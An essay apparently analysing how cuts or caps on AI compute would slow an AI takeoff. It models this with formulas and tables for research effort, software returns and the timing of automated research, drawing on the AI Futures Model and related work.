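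A limit on spending adds less than a year if algorithms keep improving at the same pace, but three years if a shortage of experiments halves that pace.

### Takeoff with a tenth of the compute

A 2026 adaptation of the AI Futures Model covers the more drastic case in which a developer suddenly loses nine tenths of its research compute. The cut falls equally on experiments, automated researchers and training. In the median case, takeoff then takes about six times as long as it would for a developer whose compute and staff stay constant during takeoff, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown would be larger relative to a developer whose compute keeps growing.

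Earlier models multiply all the compute a developer has ever used for training by the efficiency of its latest algorithms. This works badly when compute is suddenly cut. Suppose a developer has spent 100 units of compute on its best AI system, adds 10 more each month, and then discovers an algorithm that is twice as efficient. In the earlier models, its effective compute jumps from 100 to 200 at once, as if the discovery had improved training that finished years ago. The adapted model applies the new algorithm only to compute spent from then on, so the next month's 10 units count as 20 and the total reaches 120. If a cut has reduced the monthly amount to one unit, the total reaches only 102, because the developer has little new compute to use with the algorithm.

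The size of the slowdown follows from a few steps. Let T be the compute that goes into training each year, S the efficiency of the software and E the effective compute accumulated so far. Each year adds T × S to E, so

rate of progress = T × S / E

Cutting T tenfold makes progress ten times slower at first. The rate of progress then recovers somewhat, because software keeps improving while E barely grows. If T stays constant, the rate settles at the level where E grows as fast as S.

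Software also improves more slowly after the cut, because research effort falls by a factor k. This factor is probably well below 10, since researchers can run the most promising experiments and drop the rest. In a poll by the AI Futures Project, AI researchers thought that ten times the experiment compute would raise research effort only about 2.5-fold. Improvements get harder as software gets better, at a rate given by b, which plays the same role as β in the explosion condition.

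If takeoff is N times slower, the developer with less compute must have software that is 10/N times better to reach any given capability. That software is harder to improve by a factor of (10/N)^b. The total slowdown is therefore

N = k × (10/N)^b

which gives

N = k^(1/(1+b)) × 10^(b/(1+b))

With k at 3.2 and b at 1, takeoff slows by a factor N of √3.2 × √10, or about 5.7. If b is 0, improvements never get harder and takeoff slows only by a factor of k, or 3.2. If b is very large, software hardly improves and takeoff slows by the full factor of ten.

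| Fall in research effort (k) | Slowdown if b = 0.5 | Slowdown if b = 1 | Slowdown if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 3.2-fold | 4.7 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| 5-fold | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

The slowdown stays large across these values because training gets ten times less compute in every case. It also depends little on when the cut happens. In simulations with median settings, the slowdown ranged from 5.2 to about 6 for cuts at different levels of capability, and was about 5 for a cut two years before the automated coder. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast software is improving now. The model may understate the slowdown because it treats all training as one continuous run, and a developer that had to train a new kind of AI model from scratch would lose more time.

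### Slower growth instead of a sudden cut

An international agreement or the destruction of data centres might cause a tenfold cut. An economic limit would let developers keep their existing chips but slow purchases of new ones, and investors would probably apply it in stages.

Other runs of the AI Futures Model come closer to this situation. They stop the growth of compute for experiments and training without removing any existing chips.

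| Growth in compute | Automated coder arrives | Time from automated coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

These runs use Daniel Kokotajlo's older settings, which give later dates than his current forecasts, so the differences between the rows matter more than the dates. Stopping growth in 2027 delays the automated coder by nine years, while stopping growth in 2029 delays it by only about one. In both cases takeoff takes at least three times as long.

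Timing matters so much because losing new compute slows software progress gradually. In the model, extra compute for experiments supplies about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort. Without it, software progress averages about half its former rate over the first twelve years and eventually falls to about 30 per cent. Training compute, the other main source of progress, has also stopped growing, so overall progress is about a quarter as fast as before. If AI is only a year from automating coding when compute growth stops, it can cover most of the remaining distance before the slowdown has much effect, but takeoff comes later and is slowed more.

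An economic limit would be milder than the slowdown in these runs, because compute could still grow 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year if spending on it stayed a constant share of output.

### The burst after automation

Takeoff could begin quickly even if the software feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself. Once AI systems could do all AI research, a developer could run a huge number of them, each thinking much faster than a human. Greenblatt and Lifland argue for this in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* by imagining a laboratory with fewer researchers and much less time than today's, but the same total compute. Anyone who expects that laboratory to make much less progress than today's should also expect one with many fast automated researchers to make much more. The argument is reasonable, but if experiments are already the main constraint, adding researchers could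 help much less than removing them would hurt.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency now triples every year, doubling about every seven and a half months. Suppose also that automation makes the next doubling ten times faster and that the stock of chips stays fixed. The table shows how long progress would take for different values of r, the returns to software research.

| | First 8 doublings (256-fold) | First 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
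|---|---|---|
| No automation, present pace | 5 years | 13 years |
| r = 0.7 | 21 months | 69 years |
| r = 1 | 6 months | 15 months |
| r = 1.2 | 4 months | 6 months |

With r at 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before. Progress is still faster than today's for the first eight doublings, so the developer gains five years of software progress in less than two years. After that, progress is slower than today's and keeps slowing. The million-fold column holds only if r stays constant, which is unlikely over such a long range.

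The burst would be smaller if automation came gradually, because earlier systems would already have found the easiest improvements. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) projects that research output could rise 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 without full automation, if compute keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at current rates. In one run of the AI Futures Model that narrowly fails to produce lasting acceleration, the first year after full automation brings a little over two years' worth of progress.

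It would also be smaller if models could learn difficult new skills only when developers train the next version. Automated researchers might then think hundreds of times faster than people and still wait months to learn from their own discoveries. A strong loop would also be limited by the minimum time per round of improvement described in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In the last row of the table, the twentieth doubling takes less than three days. If training and testing a new model took longer than that, progress would be slower than the table shows. A developer short of chips would reach this limit sooner, since each training run would take longer.

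If compute keeps growing, a weak loop can make progress permanently faster. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* gives the multiplier from the loop as 1 / (1 − r), where r counts only the contribution of researchers. If r is 0.7, a 1 per cent improvement in software yields another 0.7 per cent, then 0.49 per cent and so on, for a total of 3.3 per cent. Automated researchers would also multiply faster than companies can hire people. Davidson's best guesses for all the inputs also happen to make software progress 3.3 times as fast. If software now accounts for half of AI progress, total progress would be about 2.1 times as fast.

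The calculator assumes that compute keeps growing exponentially, which is what a spending limit would prevent. If the number of automated researchers depends on the stock of chips and the efficiency of the software, the long-run rates on a logarithmic scale are

growth of software = r / (1 − r) × growth of compute

With r at 0.7, software improves 2.3 times as fast as compute grows. If compute grew fourfold a year, software would improve about 25-fold. If compute grew only 1.5-fold, software would improve 2.6-fold, slightly slower than the threefold rate of recent years. With a weak loop, a spending limit could slow progress to roughly its present pace or below, even though machines did all the research. The formula leaves out experiments and the gain from training smarter researchers, so these rates are only illustrative.

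### Does a late takeoff run faster?

Some people expect a delayed takeoff to be faster because developers will have accumulated more chips by then. Doubling compute makes takeoff about 1.7 times as fast, according to the tenfold-cut formula run in reverse with k = 3.2 and b = 1. If compute grew 1.4-fold a year, a takeoff that began in 2035 would have 7.5 times as much compute as one that began in 2029, and would run between four and five times as fast.

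Whether this applies depends on the cause of the delay. If a missing idea is delaying takeoff, chips pile up in the meantime and the argument holds. If a shortage of compute is delaying it, chips are accumulating slowly. Suppose that takeoff begins when effective compute reaches 1,000 times today's level. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that takes about 2.8 years, and developers then have 47 times as much compute as today. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles, it takes 6.3 years, and developers have only 13 times as much. The later takeoff starts with better software but about a quarter of the chips, and by the same formula it takes about 2.7 times as long.

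The speed of takeoff also depends on whether investment can still grow when takeoff begins. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that investing earlier does not raise the maximum speed of takeoff if investment would have reached its limit before takeoff anyway. If takeoff begins before investment reaches that limit, more investment makes it significantly faster. Investors who see an early takeoff happening could therefore speed it up further by adding money, while a late takeoff would depend more on AI's own earnings.

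### Four cases

The effect of a spending limit depends on whether AI has automated its own research by the time the limit is reached, and on whether r is above or below 1.

| When growth in compute slows | Software loop | Start of takeoff | Speed of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | Weak | Possibly years later | A burst from fewer chips, then roughly today's pace or slower |
| Before automation | Strong | Possibly years later | Slower at first, then accelerating |
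| After automation | Weak | Unchanged | A full burst that fades as growth in compute slows |
| After automation | Strong | Unchanged | Little change if software improves quickly enough |

The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts put automated research in 2027. If they are right, the last two rows apply to a limit in 2028 or 2029. If AI still can't do most research by then, the first two rows apply, and the limit could turn a difference of a few years in when AI reaches that point into a much longer one.

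Existing estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold, so nobody can yet say with confidence which loop is the real one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement to flawed data and models. The scenario in the second row could be the most misleading for people preparing for advanced AI. They might take a long delay before takeoff as evidence that progress had slowed permanently, even though most of the remaining improvement would arrive within a year or two of automation.
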